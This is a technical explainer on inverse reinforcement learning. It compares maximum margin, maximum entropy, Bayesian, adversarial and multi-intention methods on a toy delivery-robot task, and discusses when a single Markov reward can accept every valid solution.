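Maximum margin methods develop Ng and Russell's idea of favouring rewards under which the expert wins clearly. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, in *Maximum Margin Planning*, learn costs under which the optimal policy mimics the expert. The demonstration has to beat every other policy by a margin, which Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, describe as scaled by a loss. In terms of returns, for a demonstration of route A and every route r,

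G(A) ≥ G(r) + L(r) − ζ.

The loss L(r) measures how far r departs from the demonstration. The slack ζ ≥ 0 lets the method violate the condition, but with a penalty. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives a version that minimises ½‖w‖² plus the average slack over the demonstrations.

Let the loss be 0 for A and 1 for any other route. With corridor features, the goal's weight cancels, so minimizing the sum of squared weights sets it to zero. The conditions for B and C are identical, so both corridors get the same weight b, and A's corridor needs b + 1. The sum of squares (b + 1)² + 2b² is smallest at b = −1/3, which gives learned rewards of 2/3 for A and −1/3 for each of B and C, with no slack. This is the A-bonus reward minus a constant. A loss that counts the steps a route doesn't share with the demonstration also treats B and C alike,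 because neither shares any steps with it.

Hazard features make things worse, even though they make A and B identical. Because G(A) = G(B) for any weights, the condition for B always needs a slack of 1. Each demonstration has a single slack variable for all the alternatives, so the slack needed for the acceptable B also satisfies the condition for the unacceptable C. Penalising wet floors then gains nothing, and the optimal weights are all zero.

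The designer can fix this by setting the loss for B to zero. The method then learns a weight of −1 on wet floors and needs no slack. But the designer has to know already that B is acceptable.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argue in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the margin approach has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and much better than every alternative. Their examples are imperfect experts and planners that capture only part of the relevant state. The same problem arises when a task has two equally good solutions, even if the expert is perfect.

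A margin can also be used to pick one reward from an estimated feasible set. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback*, estimate the set by linear programming and suggest choosing the reward with the largest gap between the expert and, for example, a uniformly random policy. Their method gives zero reward to any state-action pair absent from the data. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so on the delivery task each step of route A gets 1 and every other step gets 0. The returns are (2, 0, 0), and B again ties with C.

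### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues keep the requirement to match the expert's features and add a tiebreaker. Among all the probability distributions over routes that match, they choose the one with the highest entropy, which shows no preference beyond what the matching requires. Write f(r) for the feature counts of route r. Maximising −Σ P(r) log P(r) with a multiplier for each matched feature, collected in w, gives

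−log P(r) + w·f(r) + constant = 0,

and therefore

P(r) = exp(w·f(r)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The multipliers act as reward weights, so w·f(r) is the return of the route. Routes with equal returns are equally likely, and one more unit of return makes a route e ≈ 2.72 times as likely. Under the true reward, the three routes have probabilities of 42%, 42% and 16%, the same as for the soft-optimal expert with λ = 1.

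The formula is exact when each action has only one possible outcome, as in the delivery task. When outcomes are random, the original method also includes the environment's randomness in the entropy, which Rawat and Rust say biases it towards risky actions. A later version, maximum causal entropy, includes only the policy's randomness.

Suppose nine demonstrations go through A and one goes through B. With corridor features, the model has to reproduce these shares, so P(A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.1. The gap in return between A and B is then

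ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

The true gap is zero, but the model has converted how often the expert used each corridor into how much the expert valued it. An agent that maximises this learned reward takes A on every run, so it varies less than the expert did. An agent that samples from P(r) takes B on one run in ten. Neither agent takes C, because its share has to be zero, which drives its weight down without limit.

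With only the wet-floor feature, the weight on wet floors falls without limit, because none of the same ten demonstrations crosses one, and P(C) approaches zero. The feature doesn't distinguish A from B, so each gets a probability of one half. If all ten demonstrations had used A, the result would be the same, and the learned policy would use B on half its runs although the expert never did.

In practice the weights stay finite because methods penalise large values, which is called regularisation. Ziebart and colleagues note that penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values, a common choice, amounts to letting the model's feature counts differ slightly from the observed ones. Let β be the permitted difference for each feature. The results for the expert who always takes A are as follows.

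| Permitted difference β | Shares of A, B, C with corridor features | Shares of A, B, C with the wet-floor feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 |
| 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

With corridor features, stronger regularisation shifts the robot from purely copying the expert towards following the goal-only reward, and B and C stay tied throughout. With the wet-floor feature, stronger regularisation only makes the robot less careful.

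A model that chooses whole routes can also give different results from one that chooses one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths between two places. One path leaves the starting point by its own road, while the other two share a first road and then split. Their model, which chooses whole routes, gives each path a probability of one third. A model that chooses each action by the best total reward available after it splits evenly at the first junction, so the separate path gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. On the return journey, the same paths get different shares. Such a model can therefore give equally good solutions different probabilities just because of where the roads split. The delivery task has only one real choice, so the two models agree there.

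Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on about 13,000 trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the remaining 7,403.

| Method | Average share of route distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| One action at a time | 77.3% | 50.4% |
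| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum entropy model had the best score of the four, by a small but statistically significant margin. These scores, like the share of matched state-action pairs described earlier, measure only agreement with the expert's choice, so they are weak evidence of how well any of the methods recognises acceptable alternatives.

### Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods keep several candidate rewards and assign a probability to each. They multiply each reward's prior probability by the likelihood of the demonstrations under that reward, then rescale the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. The first such method, by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, assumes a Boltzmann expert, who takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of a coefficient times the action's value. Rawat and Rust note that this treats variation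 in the expert's actions as error in optimising.

Take the true, goal-only and A-bonus rewards as the only candidates, with equal priors and a coefficient of 1. The probability that the expert takes A is

- e²/(e² + 2e) ≈ 0.576 under the A-bonus reward;
- e/(2e + 1) ≈ 0.422 under the true reward;
- 1/3 under the goal-only reward.

If the expert takes A five times, the likelihoods are the fifth powers of these numbers: 0.0635, 0.0134 and 0.0041. Dividing each by their sum gives posteriors of about 0.78 for the A-bonus reward, 0.17 for the true reward and 0.05 for the goal-only reward. After 20 choices of A, the A-bonus reward has a posterior of 0.998.

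This inference is sound if the expert chooses afresh on every run. An expert who doesn't care whether they use A or B will then rarely pick A five times in a row, so five choices of A are evidence that the expert likes something about A, perhaps better lighting that nobody recorded as a feature. If the expert had taken A three times and B twice, the true reward would have had a posterior of 0.51, against 0.33 for the A-bonus reward.

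A problem arises when the five choices aren't separate decisions. The expert may have picked a corridor on the first day and used it ever since, in which case the five recordings contain only one choice. Or the expert may take whichever of the best corridors comes first on the building plan, in which case all three rewards predict A with certainty.

| How the expert chooses | A-bonus reward | True reward | Goal-only reward |
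|---|---|---|---|
| Afresh on each run, as a Boltzmann expert | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Once, as a Boltzmann expert, then repeats | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| First optimal corridor on the plan | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The recordings are identical in all three rows. A method that assumes the first row when the second or third is true wrongly treats a habit as a preference, and its confidence in that error grows with every repetition. A strong prior only delays this. If the building manager initially thinks the true reward is 100 times as probable as the A-bonus reward, the A-bonus reward still becomes the more probable of the two at the 15th recording.

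The solution also depends on how the learner uses the posterior. According to Osa and colleagues, Ramachandran and Amir used the average reward, weighted by the posterior, while Choi and Kim later proposed using the single most probable reward. In the first row of the table, the most probable reward is the A-bonus reward, which ties B with C. The average reward gives returns of about 1.78 for A, 1 for B and 0.83 for C. If corridor A closes, an agent trained on the average reward goes through B and stays dry.

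Averaging's apparent advantage here depends on the list of candidates, which includes a reward with a wet floor in C but none with a wet floor in B. Adding the mirror-image reward, with returns of (1, 0, 1) and the same prior as the true reward, makes B and C tie again. The demonstrations support both rewards equally, so only the prior can favor one over the other.

Margin methods also contain a prior, though it is less visible. Rawat and Rust report that Ng and Russell's original margin method gives the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards that are zero in most places. Such a prior can be sensible for a task with one goal, but it contains no information about which unused corridor is dangerous.

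### Adversarial learning

Adversarial methods train two models against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent learns to produce steps that the discriminator can't tell apart from the expert's. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, solves

min over π, max over D of E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π),

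where D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimate that a step came from the expert, and H(π) is the entropy of the agent's policy. Write dᴱ and d^π for how often the expert and the agent take each step. As Rawat and Rust explain, the best discriminator is

D*(s, a) = dᴱ(s, a) / (dᴱ(s, a) + d^π(s, a)).

If the agent tries corridor B or C, the expert's frequency there is zero, so D* is zero and the reward log D* is minus infinity. An unrestricted discriminator works like feature matching with a separate feature for every state-action pair, so the agent ends up on A. The entropy term may lead it to try the other corridors occasionally, each equally often.

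Once the agent matches the expert, D* is one half on every step they take, and the discriminator no longer contains a reward that distinguishes good steps from bad. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a 2018 method by Fu and colleagues, aims to leave a usable reward behind. It builds the agent's policy into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)).

Only the function f has to be learned. At the ideal end of training, π equals the expert's policy πᴱ and D equals one half. One half means that the two terms in the denominator are equal, so exp(f(s, a)) = π(a|s), and therefore

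f(s, a) = log πᴱ(a|s).

If the expert has nine runs through A and one through B, f is −0.11 for entering A and −2.30 for entering B. The gap is ln 9, as with maximum entropy. If the expert always takes A, f is 0 for A and minus infinity for both B and C, so the ideal reward penalises B, an acceptable solution that the expert never showed, as heavily as C, a failure.

AIRL doesn't use f directly as its final reward. It splits f into a reward g and a shaping function h of the state:

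f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The split is meant to make g usable in other environments, but it doesn't correct the lower reward for B. The h terms, the potential shaping described earlier, only shift reward in time, so they leave the reward gaps between routes unchanged. If f gives A ln 9 more reward than B, so does g.

Cao and colleagues' formula gives the reward log π(a|s) when λ is 1 and every state value is zero. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward fits any behaviour perfectly, sensible or not. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that a method has found what the expert wanted.

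Real networks output finite values, and the agent stops visiting B once the discriminator learns to reject it. Rawat and Rust cite a result by Kang and colleagues that methods like GAIL leave action values undetermined where the expert never goes. The penalty a trained network gives B may therefore depend on how training went and on how the network generalises from A.

### What decides between copying and substituting

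The table shows each method's result for the expert who always takes A, under both lists of features. The Bayesian row is based on five choices and gives the most probable candidate reward that the features can express. Hazard features can't express the A-bonus reward, so the true reward is the most probable under them, with a posterior of 0.77. The other rows ignore any small amount of exploration.

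| Method | Corridor features | Hazard features |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | A | A, B or any mixture |
| Maximum margin, equal loss for B and C | A | Any route, since the reward is zero |
| Maximum entropy | A | A and B, half each |
| Bayesian inference | A | A or B |
| Adversarial, with an entropy bonus | A | A and B, half each |

The results in the table vary more between feature sets than between methods. With corridor features, every method copies the expert, and with hazard features, all but maximum margin accept B and reject C. Choi and Kim, cited by Osa and colleagues, suggest that maximum margin, maximum entropy and other methods all have a Bayesian interpretation, which makes the similarity less surprising. If so, much of the difference between the methods comes from their priors and their assumptions about how the expert chooses.

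The expert entered neither B nor C, so any method whose features, prior, loss and regularisation treat the two alike gives them the same reward. To prefer B to C, the learner needs something that distinguishes them, such as a wet-floor feature, a prior that makes hazards more likely in C, a loss that exempts B, or a demonstration that passes through B.

Hand-picked features are a simple way to do this, but they are hard for the designer to choose. Neu and Szepesvári consider it unrealistic to assume that the features are known precisely. The agent copies a habit if the designer includes an unnecessary feature, and it crosses the wet floor if a necessary one is missing. Osa and colleagues note that complex robot tasks often need rewards that are nonlinear in the features, and many newer methods represent these rewards with neural networks. A network that takes camera images as input can distinguish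 the corridors by the colour of their walls, so it starts out closer to corridor features than to hazard features. It may still give B a high reward if B looks like A and C looks wet, but that depends on the network's architecture, its regularisation and the other images in its training data.

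## What changes when the demonstrations show several solutions?

A demonstration through corridor B gives the learner a reason to rank B above C, even if the designer's features and prior treat the two alike. In the earlier maximum entropy example, with nine runs through A and one through B, the robot would go through B if A closed. But when demonstrations vary, a learner may blend two solutions into a behavior that matches neither, or keep one and lose the other. It also has to decide whether the variation comes from one expert with two good options, from people who want different things, or from people who are worse at the task.

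### Averaging solutions and dropping them

Suppose a robot has to drive past a pillar one metre wide. Let x be its sideways position in metres as it passes, with the pillar between −0.5 and 0.5. The expert passes on the left in half the runs and on the right in the other half, with x averaging −1 on the left and +1 on the right and a standard deviation of 0.2 on each side. The distribution of x therefore has two peaks, or modes, one for each solution. The learner's policy is a bell curve (a Gaussian), which is a common choice for continuous actions and has only one peak.

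Many methods fit the policy by bringing the learner's distribution q close to the expert's distribution p. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which isn't symmetric and so comes in two versions:

- forward: KL(p‖q) = E_p[log p(x) − log q(x)];
- reverse: KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x)].

Maximum likelihood maximises the average of log q(x) over the demonstrations, which amounts to minimising the forward divergence. This divergence becomes very large if q gives a low probability to anything the expert does, so the single curve stretches to cover both sides of the pillar. The reverse divergence averages over the learner's behaviour, so it heavily penalises going where the expert never goes but only lightly penalises leaving out a solution.

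| Learner's policy | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence | Chance of hitting the pillar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wide curve centred on the pillar | 0.94 | 3.7 | 38% |
| One narrow curve on the right | 24.3 | 0.69 | 0.6% |
| Two narrow curves, one on each side | 0 | 0 | 0.6% |

Maximum likelihood gives the wide curve, whose most probable path runs straight into the pillar, a failure called mode averaging. Minimising the reverse divergence gives a narrow curve that passes the pillar safely but always on the same side, which is called mode dropping. A narrow curve on the left would score the same 0.69, so the side depends on where training starts.

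Both failures happen only when the policy can't represent two separate solutions, since the two-peaked policy in the last row brings either divergence to zero. Averaging also does no harm in the delivery task, because there is nothing between corridors A and B to crash into. The average of the two is a policy that takes each corridor half the time.

Trained networks don't always fail in the way the theory suggests. Hsiao, Kuo and Sun (2019), in *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors*, cloned a simulated robot arm's movements towards four targets, using 600 unlabelled demonstrations for each target. The cloned policy reached a target in only 133 of 400 trials, and 98 of those successes were at the same target, so it had mostly dropped the other three modes. Hsiao and colleagues then added a second network that assigns each whole demonstration to one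 of four categories. With the category as an extra input, the policy succeeded in 98% of trials.

### Keeping every demonstrated solution in the reward

A learned reward can keep a solution that the learned policy drops. In *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards*, Freymuth, Becker and Neumann (2021) build a reward from a series of discriminators. Their method, V-IRL, defines the reward of a trajectory x as maximum entropy methods do, as the logarithm of its probability under the expert, up to a constant. This probability is unknown, so V-IRL starts from a rough model q₀ and corrects it step by step.

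At the ideal end of training, the first discriminator, φ₀, outputs log(p(x)/q₀(x)), which is exactly the correction that log q₀(x) needs. Real discriminators are imperfect, so a second one corrects the remaining error, and so on. After T rounds the reward is

R(x) = log q₀(x) + φ₀(x) + φ₁(x) + … + φ_{T−1}(x).

Suppose the expert passes the pillar equally often on each side, but the model goes left 90% of the time. The ideal correction is log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 for the left and log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for the right. Adding these to log 0.9 and log 0.1 gives both sides the same reward, log 0.5. The side the model neglects gets a large positive correction, so its reward stays as high as the other side's. V-IRL also draws half of the comparison trajectories from a smoothed copy of the demonstrations, so that training covers every demonstrated solution.

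Freymuth and colleagues tested V-IRL on two simulated tasks, each with 8,000 demonstrations drawn from a known reward. One baseline cloned the demonstrations with a multi-peaked policy and used that policy's log-probability as the reward. The other was AIRL, which they adapted to such policies. The first task was to recover a distribution over points in a plane with between 5 and 50 peaks. V-IRL performed better than either baseline as the number of peaks grew.

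In the second task, a walker takes five steps and can go up or down at each, which gives 32 equally good paths. The policies used during training had ten components, too few to give each path its own. The researchers then trained new policies with 25 components on the finished rewards. The new policy trained on V-IRL's reward found paths that the training policy had missed, while the one trained on the adapted AIRL reward mostly repeated paths already found.

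The expert's demonstrations covered all 32 paths, including those the policy missed. The experiment therefore shows that a reward can preserve demonstrated solutions that the policy dropped, but it doesn't test whether the reward is also high for good solutions that the expert never showed. Freymuth and colleagues also argue that an agent could switch to the remaining paths if obstacles blocked some of them. They illustrate this with a drawing but report no experiment of this kind. The argument is reasonable for demonstrated paths, but because the reward is a log-probability, it is still higher for solutions the expert used more often, as in maximum entropy.

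### A few human demonstrations

Freymuth, Schreiber and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Versatile Behavior from Demonstrations by Matching Geometric Descriptors*, replaced the thousands of artificial demonstrations with at most 30 human ones per main experiment. They asked people to vary their solutions and discarded failed attempts. Their method, VIGOR, represents a movement by geometric descriptors, such as the distance from the robot's hand to each target and the smoothness of the motion. A discriminator compares the descriptors of human and robot movements, and VIGOR adjusts the robot's five-component policy to reduce the reverse divergence between them. Distances to a target keep their meaning when the target moves, so the same discriminator works for new layouts.

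In the reaching tasks, a robot arm had to touch one target area and finish in another. VIGOR learned from five demonstrations in each of six layouts, and the researchers tested it on six new ones. Only VIGOR and an adapted version of D-REX, which learns a reward by ranking demonstrations above noisier copies, consistently came close to both targets. The D-REX policies often settled on one or two solutions, while most of VIGOR's components found solutions that differed from each other.

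The other task was to push a box to a given position and angle, from either the inside or the outside. The methods learned from three demonstrations in each of six layouts. VIGOR succeeded consistently in new layouts, while the other methods barely moved the box closer to its goal, and some moved it further away. With 24 training layouts, VIGOR almost matched the human demonstrators' accuracy. A real robot pushed the box from the inside when following one of VIGOR's plans and from the outside when following another.

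The main scores are for the best of VIGOR's five components, so they show that it found at least one good solution. The evidence for variety comes mostly from plots of the movements. Unlike V-IRL, VIGOR doesn't produce a reward that can be reused. It produces policies for known layouts and has to be trained again for a new one.

The descriptors serve much the same purpose as the hazard features in the delivery task, and performance fell when the researchers replaced them with joint angles and target positions. The descriptors also carry the same risk, because ones that record only target distances and smoothness would not register a glass beside one of the arm's possible paths.

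### One objective or several

Both Freymuth papers treat varied demonstrations as different ways of doing one task. Variation can also come from different objectives. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who may want a safe trip to the shops on one day and a fast trip to work on another. Its method sorts trajectories into clusters and learns a reward for each.

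The method starts with random rewards and alternates between two steps. In the first, it estimates the probability that trajectory i belongs to cluster j,

zᵢⱼ ∝ ρⱼ ∏ πⱼ(a|s),

where ρⱼ is the cluster's estimated share of all trajectories, πⱼ is a policy that favours better actions under the cluster's reward, and the product runs over the steps of the trajectory. In the second, it refits each cluster's reward, giving each trajectory a weight of zᵢⱼ, and updates the shares.

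Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested this on a small grid with puddles. Five trajectories came from an expert who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The researchers allowed five clusters, and the method found two distinct policies; the other three clusters were copies of these. One trajectory from the expert who ignored puddles was ambiguous, and after the first round the method gave it a 0.3 probability of coming from the other expert.

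The method can easily infer a preference from a single path. In one demonstration, the expert took a shortest route to the goal that happened to miss the puddles. Many shortest routes were available, so the expert might have picked this one by chance. Maximum likelihood still favours a reward that penalises puddles, because this makes the observed route more probable and its alternatives less so.

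In a driving simulator, a person imitated four drivers who differed in whether they avoided collisions and whether they minded leaving the road. Given a new recording of one driver, the clustering method learned a better policy than methods that used only that recording or pooled all the data. Pooling data from a driver who avoids collisions and one who seeks them could suggest that collisions don't matter.

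People may also change objectives partway through a trajectory. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM; Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the trajectory so far. At each step, the network gives each intention a probability, which PRISM multiplies by the probability of the observed action under that intention's reward. PRISM then rescales these products and uses them to weight the step when fitting each reward.

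PRISM separated the movements of ten thirsty mice in a maze into seeking water, going home and exploring. On recordings of people operating a robot arm, it found phases that the researchers named approach or depart, grasp, carry and idle. The results are weaker on a simulated task with known rewards, where an agent gives up on a goal after repeated obstructions. Sheng and colleagues state that PRISM had the lowest error for both of the agent's intentions, but in their table a method with only one reward has an error of 2.06 for the "goal" intention, against 2.40 for PRISM. PRISM was better on the "abandon" intention, with 5.60 against 6.74.

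Someone still has to choose the number of intentions. On the robot data, the log-likelihood of held-out recordings rose from −2.52 with one intention to −1.17 with four and −0.82 with six, and showed no sign of levelling off. Sheng and colleagues used four because additional ones picked out brief gripper adjustments that didn't look like separate behaviours. A better fit is therefore weak evidence of another objective, since an extra reward can also capture variation in how someone pursues the same objective.

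Sometimes more demonstrations of the same kind can't show whether the expert has one reward or several. Suppose the recordings show A and B equally often, in random order. The expert may have a single reward under which A and B tie, and pick between them at random. Or there may be two rewards, one favouring A and the other B, with an equal chance of either applying on each run, independently of the other runs. Both explanations give any particular sequence of N runs a probability of (1/2)ᴺ, so they fit any set of recordings equally well.

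The choice of explanation affects what the robot does. If the two clusters have returns of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) for A, B and C, their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which correctly ties A with B and puts C last. But Babeş-Vroman and colleagues weight each cluster's reward by the cluster's probability given the newest trajectory. After a run through A, all the weight goes to the first cluster, so B ties with C again.

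Changing the environment could distinguish the two explanations. If corridor A were made slightly longer, an expert who didn't care which corridor they used would always use B, while one with a strong reason to use A on some days and B on others would carry on as before.

### Demonstrators of unequal quality

So far, the expert who takes B has been as good as the one who takes A. Now suppose we know only that the second demonstrator is nearly as good as the first. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*. They assume one optimal expert and further demonstrators whose expected return, from any state, is at most a known amount ξ below the expert's. They show how this limit shrinks the feasible reward set.

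Write ζ(s, a) for the value lost by taking action a once in state s and then following the optimal expert. For a reward to remain feasible, the losses along the second demonstrator's path must satisfy

E[Σ γᵗ ζ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξ.

The constraint affects only actions that the second demonstrator takes and the optimal expert doesn't. It adds nothing if the second demonstrator behaves exactly like the expert or if the limit is very loose.

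In the delivery task, suppose the optimal expert always takes A and a second demonstrator always takes B, losing at most 0.1. The returns must then satisfy 0 ≤ G(A) − G(B) ≤ 0.1. This rules out the A-bonus reward, whose returns are (2, 1, 1), but not the goal-only reward, because the second demonstrator reveals nothing about C. Poiani and colleagues also extend their result to demonstrators known to lose at least a certain amount. If a third demonstrator takes C and is known to lose at least 0.5, then G(A) − G(C) ≥ 0.5, which rules out the goal-only reward.

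| Demonstrators | Added constraint | True reward (1, 1, 0) | Goal-only reward (1, 1, 1) | A-bonus reward (2, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert takes A | G(A) ≥ G(B) and G(A) ≥ G(C) | Feasible | Feasible | Feasible |
| Second takes B, loses at most 0.1 | G(A) − G(B) ≤ 0.1 | Feasible | Feasible | Ruled out |
| Third takes C, loses at least 0.5 | G(A) − G(C) ≥ 0.5 | Feasible | Ruled out | Ruled out |

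Subtracting the last two constraints gives G(B) − G(C) ≥ 0.4. Every remaining reward ranks B above C, so if corridor A closes, an agent trained on any of these rewards goes through B.

The second demonstrator alone would not have been enough, partly because the rewards can be scaled down. Dividing the A-bonus reward by ten gives returns of (0.2, 0.1, 0.1), which satisfy the limit of 0.1 but still tie B with C. An upper limit on loss is informative only if something else fixes the size of the rewards, as the third demonstrator does here. A limit of exactly zero avoids the problem for B, because it makes A and B tie at any scale.

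Demonstrators who only occasionally do something new are less informative. If the second person takes B on one run in ten and loses at most 0.1 on average, B could be worse than A by as much as 1. Poiani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, estimating the smaller feasible set is at least as hard as estimating the original one, and that it can take many more samples when the extra demonstrators act very randomly.

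### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that any demonstrator is optimal. Each demonstrator has a declared upper limit on loss, and the method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. To fix the scale, it requires the rewards of all state-action pairs to be non-negative and add up to one.

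The measure of success is how far the truly optimal policy can fall short of the best return under any reward that hasn't been ruled out. This shortfall is guaranteed to be small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and the limits on their losses are tight. A second guarantee doesn't require near-optimal behaviour, but for each badly wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's limit must rule it out. This can happen when the demonstrator's loss under a correct reward is already close to the limit, so that moving towards the wrong reward pushes the loss above it.

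Kim and colleagues tested the second idea on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's average shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits how often the demonstrators do things, including their shared mistakes.

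A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it scores a perfect zero on this measure. The measure therefore shows whether the learned reward rates the best policy highly, but not whether it rates bad policies lower. A second experiment, with a small language model, tests the latter more directly. Each of five demonstrators could use one of five arithmetic tools, and the experiment measured how often the learned model scored a correct response above another that was correct or nearly correct. This rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. A constant reward would score 0.5, and the maximum entropy method averaged 0.323.

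The limits can come from someone's knowledge of the task, which the recordings don't contain. A building manager, for example, might know that a demonstrator's deliveries are nearly as good as possible. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data.

Constant rewards always satisfy the limits, so the method also needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that remain. Kim and colleagues use a largest-gap rule like that of the 2024 linear programming framework, with the average demonstrator in place of the expert. If one demonstrator always takes A, another always takes B, and both have limits near zero, this rule gives returns of about (0.5, 0.5, 0), which ranks the three corridors correctly. But C comes last only because nobody used it, and a fourth corridor that was dry and just as short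 would also get zero if no demonstrator had tried it.

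## Can one reward function accept every valid solution and reject the rest?

In the delivery task, the true reward ranks both acceptable routes above the unacceptable one. For some tasks, no reward function ranks every acceptable solution above every unacceptable one. More demonstrations, however varied, can't help the learner find one for these tasks.

### Tasks as sets of acceptable policies

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates a task from the reward function that conveys it. A task here is any non-empty set of acceptable deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. The designer first chooses this set and then looks for a reward function that leads an agent to one of the policies in it. The reward function must be Markov, so it may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything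 earlier.

Abel and colleagues consider two standards for the reward function. Under the strict standard, all acceptable policies tie for the highest return from the start state. Under the looser one, their returns may differ, as long as each is higher than the return of every unacceptable policy. Zhou and Li later called a reward function that meets the looser standard "task-aligned".

Their main theorem is that some combinations of environment and task have no suitable Markov reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates this as a claim about every finite environment, which is stronger than the original and not quite right. The delivery task is a counterexample because it has only one real choice, so a reward of 1 for the routes in any chosen set and 0 for the others meets even the strict standard.

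### Two corridors that have to match

Even when a task involves only two decisions, one reward function may be unable to accept every valid solution and reject the rest. Suppose a robot walks through two corridors in a row and can keep to the left or the right in each. Either side is fine, but switching sides between corridors would take the robot across oncoming traffic. The acceptable policies are left-left (LL) and right-right (RR), and the unacceptable ones are LR and RL.

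Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for left and right in the first corridor, and l₂ and r₂ those in the second, with any discounting included. Then

G(LL) + G(RR) = l₁ + l₂ + r₁ + r₂ = G(LR) + G(RL).

If LL and RR each had a higher return than both LR and RL, the returns of LL and RR would add up to more than those of LR and RL. The two sums are equal, so no Markov reward is task-aligned.

The robot can still learn to behave acceptably. A reward of 1 for each corridor walked on the left gives LL a return of 2, LR and RL a return of 1, and RR a return of 0. A robot trained on this reward walks LL, but RR, the other acceptable solution, has the lowest return of the four. If someone blocked the left side of the first corridor, the robot would therefore walk RL, which is unacceptable, instead of RR.

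Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure. There are two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. They show that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't make it possible for one reward function to accept both solutions and reject the rest. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must always move in that direction.

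One of their proofs suggests a quick way to spot many such tasks. Any acceptable policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the return. If the reward is task-aligned, every policy along the way must be acceptable too. You can therefore get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable one. The corridor task fails this test because getting from LL to RR means passing through LR or RL, which are both unacceptable. The grid task fails too, because an agent that goes left in every cell but one is not always going in the same direction.

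A task can pass the test and still have no task-aligned reward. Suppose there are three corridors, and the robot may switch from left to right once but never back. The acceptable policies LLL, LLR, LRR and RRR form a chain of single changes, so the task passes. But G(LLL) + G(RRR) equals G(LRL) + G(RLR), so no reward can rank both LLL and RRR above the unacceptable policies LRL and RLR.

The two standards can also give different results. If every policy except RR is acceptable in the two-corridor building, a reward of 1 for each corridor on the left is task-aligned, because the acceptable policies get returns of 2, 1 and 1 and RR gets 0. No reward meets the strict standard, because making LL, LR and RL tie requires l₁ = r₁ and l₂ = r₂, and then RR ties with them. A task-aligned reward can therefore be used to identify acceptable solutions that an agent trained on it will never choose, but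 only if someone also supplies the cut-off, which here lies between 0 and 1.

### How often the problem arises

Abel and colleagues give an exact test that uses a linear program. The test first computes how often, with discounting, each relevant policy takes each action in each state. The program then searches for rewards under which every acceptable policy scores higher than every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single change, and it maximises the smallest gap between their scores. If the largest possible gap is positive, the rewards are task-aligned, and otherwise no Markov reward is task-aligned.

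The running time is polynomial in the size of the input, but the input includes a list of every acceptable policy. With n states and k actions there are kⁿ deterministic policies, so the list can be very long. Demonstrations also don't provide this list.

Abel and colleagues measured how common the problem is by running the program on 200 random tasks per setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and more tasks met the looser standard than the strict one. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This suggests that tasks with several very different right solutions are less likely to have a suitable reward, but people don't choose tasks at random, and Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to their environments.

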